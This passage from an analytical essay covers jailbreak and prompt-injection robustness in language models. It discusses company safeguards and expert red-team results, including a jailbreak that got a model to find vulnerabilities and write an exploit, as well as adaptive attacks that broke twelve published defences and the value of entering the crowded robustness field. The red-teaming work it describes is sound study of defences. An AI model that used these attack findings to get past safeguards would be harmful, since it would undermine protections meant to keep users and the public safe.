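Attackers may also get worse answers from a jailbroken model. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions right, but two of the jailbreaks lowered its score to 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues were not much reassured by this, because the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that impair the model less.

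### Training the chatbot to resist

OpenAI also uses classifiers, but for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it put more work into the model itself. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adversarial training against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that looks for ways to make the model follow malicious instructions. Mądry and colleagues had used the same basic idea on images, with a gradient search as the attacker.

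OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra also got better at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in material it reads while working for a user, with its success rate rising from 96.23% to 99.79%.

That gain is bigger than it looks, because the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have needed about 18 attempts for a 50% chance of beating the earlier defence and about 330 for Astra, though an automated attacker can make that many quickly.

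Some of the comparisons are also biased towards the newer model. OpenAI generated its fixed set of jailbreaks with attacker models instructed to get past GPT models, so it expected earlier models to do badly. A fixed set of attacks that beat an older model also doesn't test how a newer one handles attackers who adapt to it. To reduce this problem, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training. It also ran a harder test in which different attackers read the model's answers and changed their approach, and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models there too, which is stronger evidence than its score on the fixed set.

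### How long safeguards last against experts

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to defeat them. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months for some models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a similar improvement of roughly 40 times between model generations.

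The institute's experts still beat every system they tested. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) reported that Davies's team had got hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours.

The improvement was also uneven. Davies's team needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Models whose parameters anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Companies seem to have added protections on the subjects that worried them most, and those protections have not spread to other subjects by themselves.

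Davies also compared models' capability with their resistance to jailbreaks. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and he attributed the gains to engineering work rather than greater intelligence. This is some of the best evidence against the old hope that more capable models would become robust without special effort, and the clearest sign that the new effort achieved something.

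However, time to a first jailbreak is an imperfect measure of protection. It depends on the attacker and their tools, and once a jailbreak has been found, the next person may need only minutes to use it. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, the hours an expert needs will overstate a safeguard's protection.

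A single jailbreak can lead a company to suspend a model, as happened with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with safeguards designed to prevent cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check everyone's nationality quickly, so it suspended access for all users until 1 July. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, this was the first time the US administration had ordered a company to restrict access to a model.

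Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor because much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same exploit. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming work. The 99% figure applies only to an attack that Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier will do against the next one. Anthropic thinks that making any model fully robust is probably impossible, and expects people to find more jailbreaks.

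Anthropic had already set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. For a later model, Fable 5.1, it again chose a wide safety margin but reported fewer mistaken refusals than Fable 5 had at launch. It had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. A chatbot can be this cautious more easily than an image classifier because it can refuse a doubtful request or pass it to a weaker model. An image classifier in a standard robustness test has to label every picture.

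### Twelve published defences

Defences in research papers have done much worse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on twelve of them by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. Some were meant to prevent jailbreaks and others prompt injection. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

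| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | More than 95% succeeded against each |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% succeeded |
| Separate detectors | 4 | More than 90% succeeded against three, 71% against the other |
| Hidden tests for hijacked instructions | 2 | 95% succeeded against one, and the other failed every time |

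Nasr and colleagues used several general attack methods and adapted each to the defence being tested. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of problems, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while every problem was solved by at least one participant.

The designers had mostly tested against fixed lists of old attacks, or had run somebody else's automated attack without adapting it. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the testing of image classifiers a decade earlier. One defence trained on known attacks let through only 2% of a standard set of attacks, but 96% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against it. Defences trained this way repeated a mistake from image research, where researchers had learned that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't work and that the attacks have to be regenerated as the model changes.

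These results are compatible with safeguards that hold up for hours, because the two kinds of test measure different things. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and tested whether a defence could fail, not how much work it would take. Their automated search also had access to each detector's confidence score, which an attacker normally couldn't see in a real product. The institute's experts were looking for a universal jailbreak, which is harder to find than an attack that works once. A defence can therefore delay an expert for seven hours and still count as broken by Nasr and colleagues' standard.

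The relevant standard depends on the threat. A delay of several hours, combined with monitoring and bans, may stop most people who want help with a weapon. It is much less useful against a training process that can make millions of attempts to exploit a reward model. Nasr and colleagues thought detectors were worth having against unsophisticated attackers, but found that combining several did not solve the problem.

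### Why progress is harder to measure

Two position papers from early 2025 warned that research on language models was repeating the mistakes of earlier research on images. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argued that the image research had made little progress largely because researchers chased benchmark scores without testing their defences properly. Rando and colleagues went further, and a later version of their paper is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry.

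Both papers argue, as Carlini did, that it is harder to tell whether a language model has failed. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which such judges were often only slightly better than chance. A judge can also overrate a defence that resembles it, because if both miss the same harmful answers, the defence will get a nearly perfect score.

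Some benchmarks also count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. The score then partly measures what a developer chose to prohibit rather than how well the model resists attack.

There is also no obvious limit to place on someone attacking a language model. Image researchers limited how much a picture could change because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack. But if a language model should never explain how to make a nerve agent, any input that gets it to do so counts as an attack. This test is more realistic, but it gives researchers no simple common task for comparing defences.

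Automated attacks are weaker too, because words, unlike pixels, can't change by tiny amounts. According to Nasr and colleagues, the search introduced by Zou and colleagues takes 500 rounds of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to find one short piece of text. Even then, Schwinn and colleagues report, automated attacks often fail against models with no special defence.

One of the best checks on bad research is that an unlimited attack on an image classifier should always succeed. Sabre failed this check. Researchers can't rely on it for language models, because when an unlimited automated attack fails, the defence may be good or the attack may be weak, and they can't easily tell which.

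Companies also change their products without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test. Schwinn and colleagues recommend that academics work with open models, study one kind of harm at a time and build shared leaderboards. Rando and colleagues similarly want scientific work to focus on small, precisely defined problems. They accept that demonstrating an attack on a real product can be useful, but think a paper should make clear whether its aim is a demonstration or scientific work.

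They also discuss the reply that researchers have finally stopped studying toy problems and started on the real one. This reply has some merit, since a leaderboard for images made results comparable, but progress still slowed. Better benchmarks for language models would expose bad defences sooner, but good defences might still be hard to find.

Companies have begun to develop their own measures. After restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks used in cyberattacks, because the industry had no agreed way to describe it. The scale rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 based on how much they add to existing tools, how many tasks they work for, and how easy they are to use and to find. A jailbreak that revealed a famous software flaw in December 2021, when nobody else could find it, would have scored well above zero, but it would score zero today because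 every security scanner detects the flaw. The scale is useful for deciding what to fix first, but severity scores could fall over time only because other tools have improved.

### What carried over from images

Adversarial training carried over to language models, at least in the form OpenAI uses. Gradient attacks carried over only partly, because they work on text but are slow and unreliable. Mathematical proofs that a model will withstand every attack of a certain size have been even less useful. They were already hard to scale to large image models, and Schwinn and colleagues expect the size of language models and the complexity of language to make scaling them harder.

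Anthropic's classifiers seem to draw more on language-model research than on image research. Their training data comes from a written list of rules and a model that can generate examples, and the older defences had no obvious equivalent of either. Image research might even have discouraged the approach, because it had shown that attackers could fool a classifier and its detector at the same time.

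The older field's testing standards have spread unevenly. An Anthropic system card lists tests against adaptive attackers and a public bug bounty in its contents, and OpenAI's tests include attackers that adjust to the model. But Nasr and colleagues found that most evaluations of academic defences, and some evaluations by AI companies, still relied on fixed lists of attacks. The researchers who used these lists could have read the image papers. Carlini attributed weak testing of image defences to researchers gaining little from breaking their own work, and this probably applies to language model researchers as well.

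People who learned to break image classifiers now do similar work on language models. Carlini is at Anthropic, and he and Tramèr were among the main contributors to *The Attacker Moves Second*. They still design a new attack for each defence, although the attacks differ from those used on image classifiers.

Companies have not fully adopted the standard of openness. Image researchers usually assumed that an attacker knew everything about a defence, so that its strength would not depend on secrecy. Sharma and colleagues withheld some details of their classifiers to protect the system, which is sensible for a product that people are trying to misuse. Rando and colleagues accept that complex, partly secret defences protect users, but object that outsiders cannot test them thoroughly.

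## What slow progress says about how crowded the field is

When thousands of papers have brought little progress, one more researcher may have almost no chance of solving the problem, or an unusually good chance because so little of the earlier work was useful. Their chances depend on why progress was slow. The problem could be very hard, or impossible as researchers have posed it. Much of the work could have been ineffective, or aimed at the wrong version of the problem. More than one of these can be true.

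Cotton-Barratt's formula helps to compare them. If researchers have written z papers without solving a problem, and a solution could plausibly take up to y papers, the chance that the next paper solves it is

1 / (z · ln(y/z))

Suppose there are 10,000 papers so far and a ceiling of 1,000,000. Both numbers are illustrative. The first is roughly the right size, and nobody knows the second. The next paper then has a chance of about 0.00002, or one in 46,000. If researchers had written only 100 papers on another problem with the same ceiling, the next paper's chance would be about 0.001. This 50-fold difference is the usual penalty for crowding.

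### If the problem is very hard

A harder problem has a higher ceiling. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold, to a billion papers, only lowers the next paper's chance from 0.00002 to about 0.000009, because that chance depends on the logarithm of the ceiling. Learning that robustness is much harder than people thought therefore makes it a somewhat worse problem to work on, but the number of papers already written matters far more.

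What a newcomer should do depends on why the problem is hard. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable. A robust classifier may not exist. If one does, finding it may take too many training examples or too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet.

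Bubeck and colleagues argue that a shortage of examples is probably not the obstacle to robustness. They prove that if a robust classifier exists, a learner can find one from relatively few examples, given a standard assumption about the data. The learner tests every candidate on the examples and keeps the one that does best under attack, although this could take exponentially long.

Bubeck and colleagues then construct a task where computation is the obstacle. A simple method quickly learns to classify ordinary inputs, and a few examples contain enough information to identify a robust classifier. But any algorithm that learns from statistical averages over the data, as gradient descent does, would need exponentially many queries to find that classifier. If classifying photographs resembles this task, neither more pictures nor another variation on the usual training will help. They built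 the task to be hard, though, and nobody has shown that classifying photographs resembles it.

Scaling laws provide better evidence about photographs. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict how a model will perform with more data, a larger network or more computation. In 2023, FAR AI asked for scaling laws for robustness because they would show whether robustness was catching up with other abilities or falling further behind.

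A year later, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimated that current methods would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to match human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, even with unlimited training images. That would take 25,000 leading AI chips about 3,000 years. The study's record-setting model used somewhat more than 10²¹ operations.

An extrapolation this long could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, training a network to sort tiny photographs into ten classes would take all those chips three years. A newcomer should therefore look for a more efficient method, as the study recommends, rather than train a larger network. Nobody seems to have found a much better method yet. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 model first on RobustBench.

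### If it is impossible as posed

No amount of work will solve an impossible problem, so a long run of failures should make people more suspicious that they are working on one. Suppose that before anyone started, there was a 20% chance that robustness was impossible. Suppose also that if it was possible, it would take between 10 and 1,000,000 papers. The chance that researchers would write 10,000 papers on a solvable problem and still fail is

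ln(1,000,000/10,000) / ln(1,000,000/10) = 0.4

Work on an impossible problem always fails, so by Bayes' rule

P(impossible, given failure so far) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 38%

The probability that no solution exists has nearly doubled, but a solution is still more likely to exist than not. Accounting for the possibility that there is none lowers the next paper's chance of success from 0.00002 to about 0.000013. Someone who started at a 5% probability of no solution would now be at 12%, and someone who started at 50% would be at 71%. People who started with different probabilities would therefore still disagree widely after 10,000 failures, and direct evidence of impossibility would be more useful.

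Some of that evidence is mathematical. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that for certain classes of problems, no classifier can avoid adversarial examples. Bubeck and colleagues discuss a similar result, which shows that if a smooth function turns random numbers into images, some small change to those numbers will always change the label. They reply that people seem to classify images robustly and with few errors, so the change to the image that this result allows may be too large to matter in practice.

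People do make mistakes under attack, however. In the scaling-law study, people looked at the altered pictures that had fooled its best model, and the study estimated from their answers that human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures is about 90%. The attack had changed the other tenth so much that the original labels no longer fitted, as with Fort's examples of the house and the sea. The scaling laws also level off near 90%. The human test was small, but it suggests that a perfect score on this benchmark is impossible. That can't explain why the record is only 74%, since 90% appears possible in principle.

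Researchers can sometimes avoid an impossibility by changing the problem. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) considers an attacker who can shift a network's internal representation of an input by any distance, but only in a random direction. For at least one class, such a shift can change the label nearly half the time on almost every input. The proof requires the classifier to label every input, so it doesn't apply to one that can decline to answer, as a chatbot can.

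There are also impossibility results for language models. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that no defence wrapped around a model to stop prompt injection can eliminate every failure if it keeps the model useful and if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about guardrails in general by adapting Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns the limits of mathematical proof. Vassilev, who works at the US standards agency NIST, also suggests practical ways to cope.

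These results are less discouraging for safety than they sound. A proof that some failure must exist doesn't establish how long an attacker would take to find it, or whether it would do serious harm. FAR AI's standard for a solution allows failures short of catastrophe. If the strict version of the problem is impossible, further attempts to solve it are worthless, but a newcomer could do useful work by finding out which assumption to drop.

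### If much of the past work was ineffective

Most of the defences that other researchers tested properly turned out not to work. According to O'Gara, Carlini has estimated that 90% of published defences are roughly useless. Attack papers and theory may have a better record, but suppose that only a tenth of all work on robustness is effective, including whatever work remains. The 10,000 papers then amount to 1,000 effective ones, and the ceiling of 1,000,000 becomes 100,000. An effective paper's chance of solving the problem is

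1 / (1,000 × ln 100) ≈ 0.0002

This is ten times the earlier figure. But if only one in ten of a newcomer's papers is effective, each has a chance of 0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.00002, the same as before. Discounting for poor past work raises the estimate only for people who expect to do better than the field's average.

Learning that most past papers were useless could even lower an average newcomer's chance of solving the problem. Suppose we still think a solution could take up to 1,000,000 effective papers. An effective paper's chance is now about 0.00014, so the average newcomer's is about 0.000014, a third lower than at the start. It falls because more of the problem remains than we thought, and the newcomer is no better at solving it.

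Failure is also weaker evidence that a problem is impossible when the past work was poor. If a solution takes between 10 and 1,000,000 effective papers, and only 1,000 of the 10,000 papers written so far were effective, the probability that the problem is impossible rises from 20% to 29%. It would rise to 38% if all 10,000 were effective.

Someone who knows how to run an adaptive attack can reasonably expect to avoid the field's most common mistake and so not publish a broken defence, but they still have to find one that works. Progress on CIFAR-10 slowed even after RobustBench made honest testing easy.

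The newcomer's advantage also has to be specific to robustness, because a researcher who is far more effective than average in this field might be just as far above average in another. Even an effective paper on robustness, with a 0.0002 chance of success, is only a fifth as likely to succeed as an ordinary paper on the problem with 100 papers.

Another possibility is that crowding itself makes papers less effective. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected overloaded reviewers to judge new papers by how they related to famous ones, which would discourage unusual ideas. They also expected that if too many new ideas arrived at once, none would get enough attention to spread.

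The citations fitted both predictions. Chu and Evans measured how far a paper disrupts existing work rather than develops it, and looked at papers that scored in the top 5%. The last column shows their percentages multiplied by the number of papers.

| Papers published in the subject that year | Share that were highly disruptive | Number that were highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
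| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

A field with a hundred times as many papers had only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, so large fields produced more new ideas in total but far fewer per paper.

Chu and Evans found that a field's size had an effect even after they allowed for the passage of time, but they couldn't rule out other causes. Citations also measure attention, which isn't the same as progress. But if Chu and Evans are right, even a newcomer with good technique and an excellent idea about robustness could struggle to get it published or read because it doesn't resemble the papers reviewers know.

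### If researchers worked on the wrong version

Hendrycks and colleagues warned against focusing too heavily on small norm-bounded changes and suggested studying attackers who can send a model only a limited number of queries, and defences that adapt while the model is in use. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes the field as apparently at an impasse and argues that a flawed threat model led researchers to concentrate too much on making the model itself robust. A real product has several components, and its developers can protect it with several layers of defence.

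Suppose only one in a hundred of the 10,000 papers helps with the version of robustness that matters for safety. That version then has the equivalent of 100 papers, and if its ceiling is also 1,000,000, the next paper on it has a chance of about 0.001. Another paper on the usual version would help only one time in a hundred, so its chance is about 0.00001, half the original figure. If the crowd has been working on the wrong problem, joining it is therefore an even worse idea than it first appeared.

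Slow progress against norm-bounded attacks also doesn't show that the right version of the problem is easier. Rando and colleagues consider robustness to these attacks necessary but not sufficient for real security. They argue that if researchers can't solve a small problem with exact rules, there is little hope of solving a larger one without them. On this view, the slow progress on images is a bad sign for safety too.

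The safety version may be easier in other ways, because only catastrophic failures count and a company can watch for attackers and ban them. Rando and colleagues also discuss an argument that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a chatbot should never explain how to make explosives, whereas an image classifier has to label some pictures "guacamole" and not others. They reply that an attacker can break a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

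Some newer problems are clearly harder than the old one. A few researchers are trying to build models that remain safe even if an attacker retrains them. The attacker can change the model as well as the input, so a tester has to search a space that often has a thousand times as many dimensions. A newcomer who leaves the crowded problem for this one may find that fewer people work on it because it is harder.

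The best way to test the wrong-version explanation is to put serious effort into the right version and see whether progress is faster. Companies have done this for chatbots, and experts now need much longer to break some of the safeguards. That is encouraging about misuse but much weaker evidence about helper models, which face far more attempts during training.

### When progress comes by degrees

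Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen gradually, so the formula is wrong to treat robustness as completely unsolved until somebody solves it. O'Gara pointed out that a defence that stops only some attackers can still be valuable, since most people don't know how to devise a new attack. An attacker with unlimited skill and money could train a dangerous model from scratch anyway.

This is closer to Cotton-Barratt's model of a field with many separate problems, in which each doubling of total work brings roughly the same benefit. Crowding still matters, but a newcomer's work can be useful without a complete solution. Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field.

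The field's history allows a rough estimate of the progress that comes with each doubling in the number of papers. Carlini's list had more than 1,000 papers in November 2019, and in 2024 he put the total at more than 9,000, which is about three doublings. Between the end of 2019 and 2024, the CIFAR-10 record rose by 14 points, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Among models trained only on the standard photographs, it rose by 5 points, or about 1.6 per doubling, which is the better measure of what new training methods added.

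At eight papers a day, doubling the present total of about 16,500 would take more than five years. If the pattern continued, the record would rise by between 1.6 and 4.5 points over that time, and the average paper's share would be less than 0.0003 of a point. A few papers probably account for most of the gains, so someone with an unusually good idea could do far better. But this calculation gives an average newcomer no reason to expect a large gain, even if partial progress counts.

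The formula also leaves out most of what researchers learn by failing. It uses only the fact that they haven't succeeded, but Cotton-Barratt notes that people often know more than this. Even someone with no idea how hard fusion is can be almost certain that spending another $100 on it won't solve it today. Robustness researchers can likewise see that their current methods are far from a solution. Cotton-Barratt still sees value in early work, because it adds to the total effort and so can bring a solution sooner.

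### Whether others will solve it in time

The calculations so far mostly concern diminishing returns. Slow progress has different implications for replaceability, which Feng, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats as a separate reason for choosing neglected areas.

People who leave robustness to academics may be assuming that the academics will solve it. Suppose they go on publishing about 2,900 papers a year for ten years, so that the total rises from 10,000 to 39,000. If a solution exists, the chance that they find it in that time is

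ln(39,000/10,000) / ln(1,000,000/10,000) ≈ 30%

If there is a 38% chance that the problem is impossible, this falls to about 18%. The inputs are only illustrations, but a decade of slow progress makes it hard to defend inputs that would give a very high number. Anyone who needs a solution within ten years shouldn't count on others to provide it.

It is tempting to conclude that the newcomer is badly needed. But suppose a solution is useful only if it arrives within those ten years. An extra paper then makes the difference only if the others would have finished one paper short. Again assuming that a solution exists, the chance of this is

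1 / (39,000 × ln 100) ≈ 0.000006

This is about a quarter of the chance at the start, because the extra paper now comes on top of 39,000 others. The other researchers will probably fail, and adding one more will almost certainly not change that. The remaining work could be anything from one paper to nearly a million, so a problem being "not on track" doesn't mean that a determined push would close the gap, as people often imagine. The chance of closing it would be a good reason to join if the gap were known to be small.

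If there is no deadline, an extra paper still brings the solution forward, by about three hours at 2,900 papers a year. Those three hours could be worth a great deal if the solution were valuable enough, as in Cotton-Barratt's example of fusion, but then the work is worthwhile because of the size of the benefit, not because progress is slow.

Even if nobody ever solves robustness, somebody else may well write the paper that a newcomer has in mind. This is likely if the paper is another small variation on adversarial training, which many people have the skills and equipment to try. It is less likely for work that conferences don't reward, such as carefully checking other people's defences, or for tests that require access to an unreleased model. Slow progress is no reason to think that ordinary robustness papers have become harder to replace.

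Slow progress weakens one of the two arguments for avoiding a crowded field, since we can no longer safely assume that others will solve the problem in time. The other argument, diminishing returns, still holds for most newcomers. It is weaker only for those who can do clearly better work than the field's average or who choose a version of the problem that others have neglected.

### Two opposite conclusions

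O'Gara and FAR AI looked at nearly the same record in 2023 and gave opposite advice. O'Gara wrote that ten years of slow progress suggested researchers were not on track to solve the problem, so more people should work on it. FAR AI took the modest results of so much work as a sign of low to medium tractability, and preferred alignment methods that would work even if the models were vulnerable.

Slow progress alone doesn't support O'Gara's conclusion that more people should work on adversarial robustness, because progress is also slow on impossible problems, such as building a perpetual motion machine. His case therefore depends on two other claims. He thought researchers had worked on the wrong version of the problem, neglecting language models and the defences available to a company. He also thought they had tested their defences badly, and he expected better evaluations to show them which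 ones worked. The first claim has held up better, since safeguards for chatbots improved quickly once companies put effort into them.

FAR AI was more doubtful that a change of setting would make the problem easy. It expected stopping models from exploiting flawed reward scores to be as hard as building a robust injury classifier, because a solution to either would probably solve many other robustness problems. This is a good argument against hoping for a complete solution in a new setting, but a weaker one against trying only to make attacks take more time or resources.

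*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compares improving robustness to fixing the security holes in a computer program, and FAR AI's preferred alternative to restricting what each program may do, so that a hole causes less damage. Some core part of the system still has to be trustworthy. Securing a small core should be easier than securing everything, but FAR AI acknowledged that the approach needed more work. It has few known failures partly because few people have tried it, so its tractability is much less certain than that of robustness.

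O'Gara and FAR AI disagreed less in practice than it seems. FAR AI hoped that existing work on robustness would continue, and advised people who wanted to join to be selective. It thought easy discoveries remained to be made about highly capable systems facing realistic attackers, and O'Gara wanted more research there too. They differed mainly in what they were worried about. O'Gara was worried about the misuse of chatbots, where a partial defence may be enough, while FAR AI was worried about helper models, where a partial defence may not be enough.

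Circumstances have also changed since 2023. O'Gara wanted AI companies to put more effort into robustness, and several now have large teams protecting their chatbots, so his argument for adding one more person to that work is weaker than when he made it. No angry customers or government orders draw the same attention to helper models, so FAR AI's reasons for designing around those models' weaknesses have weakened less.
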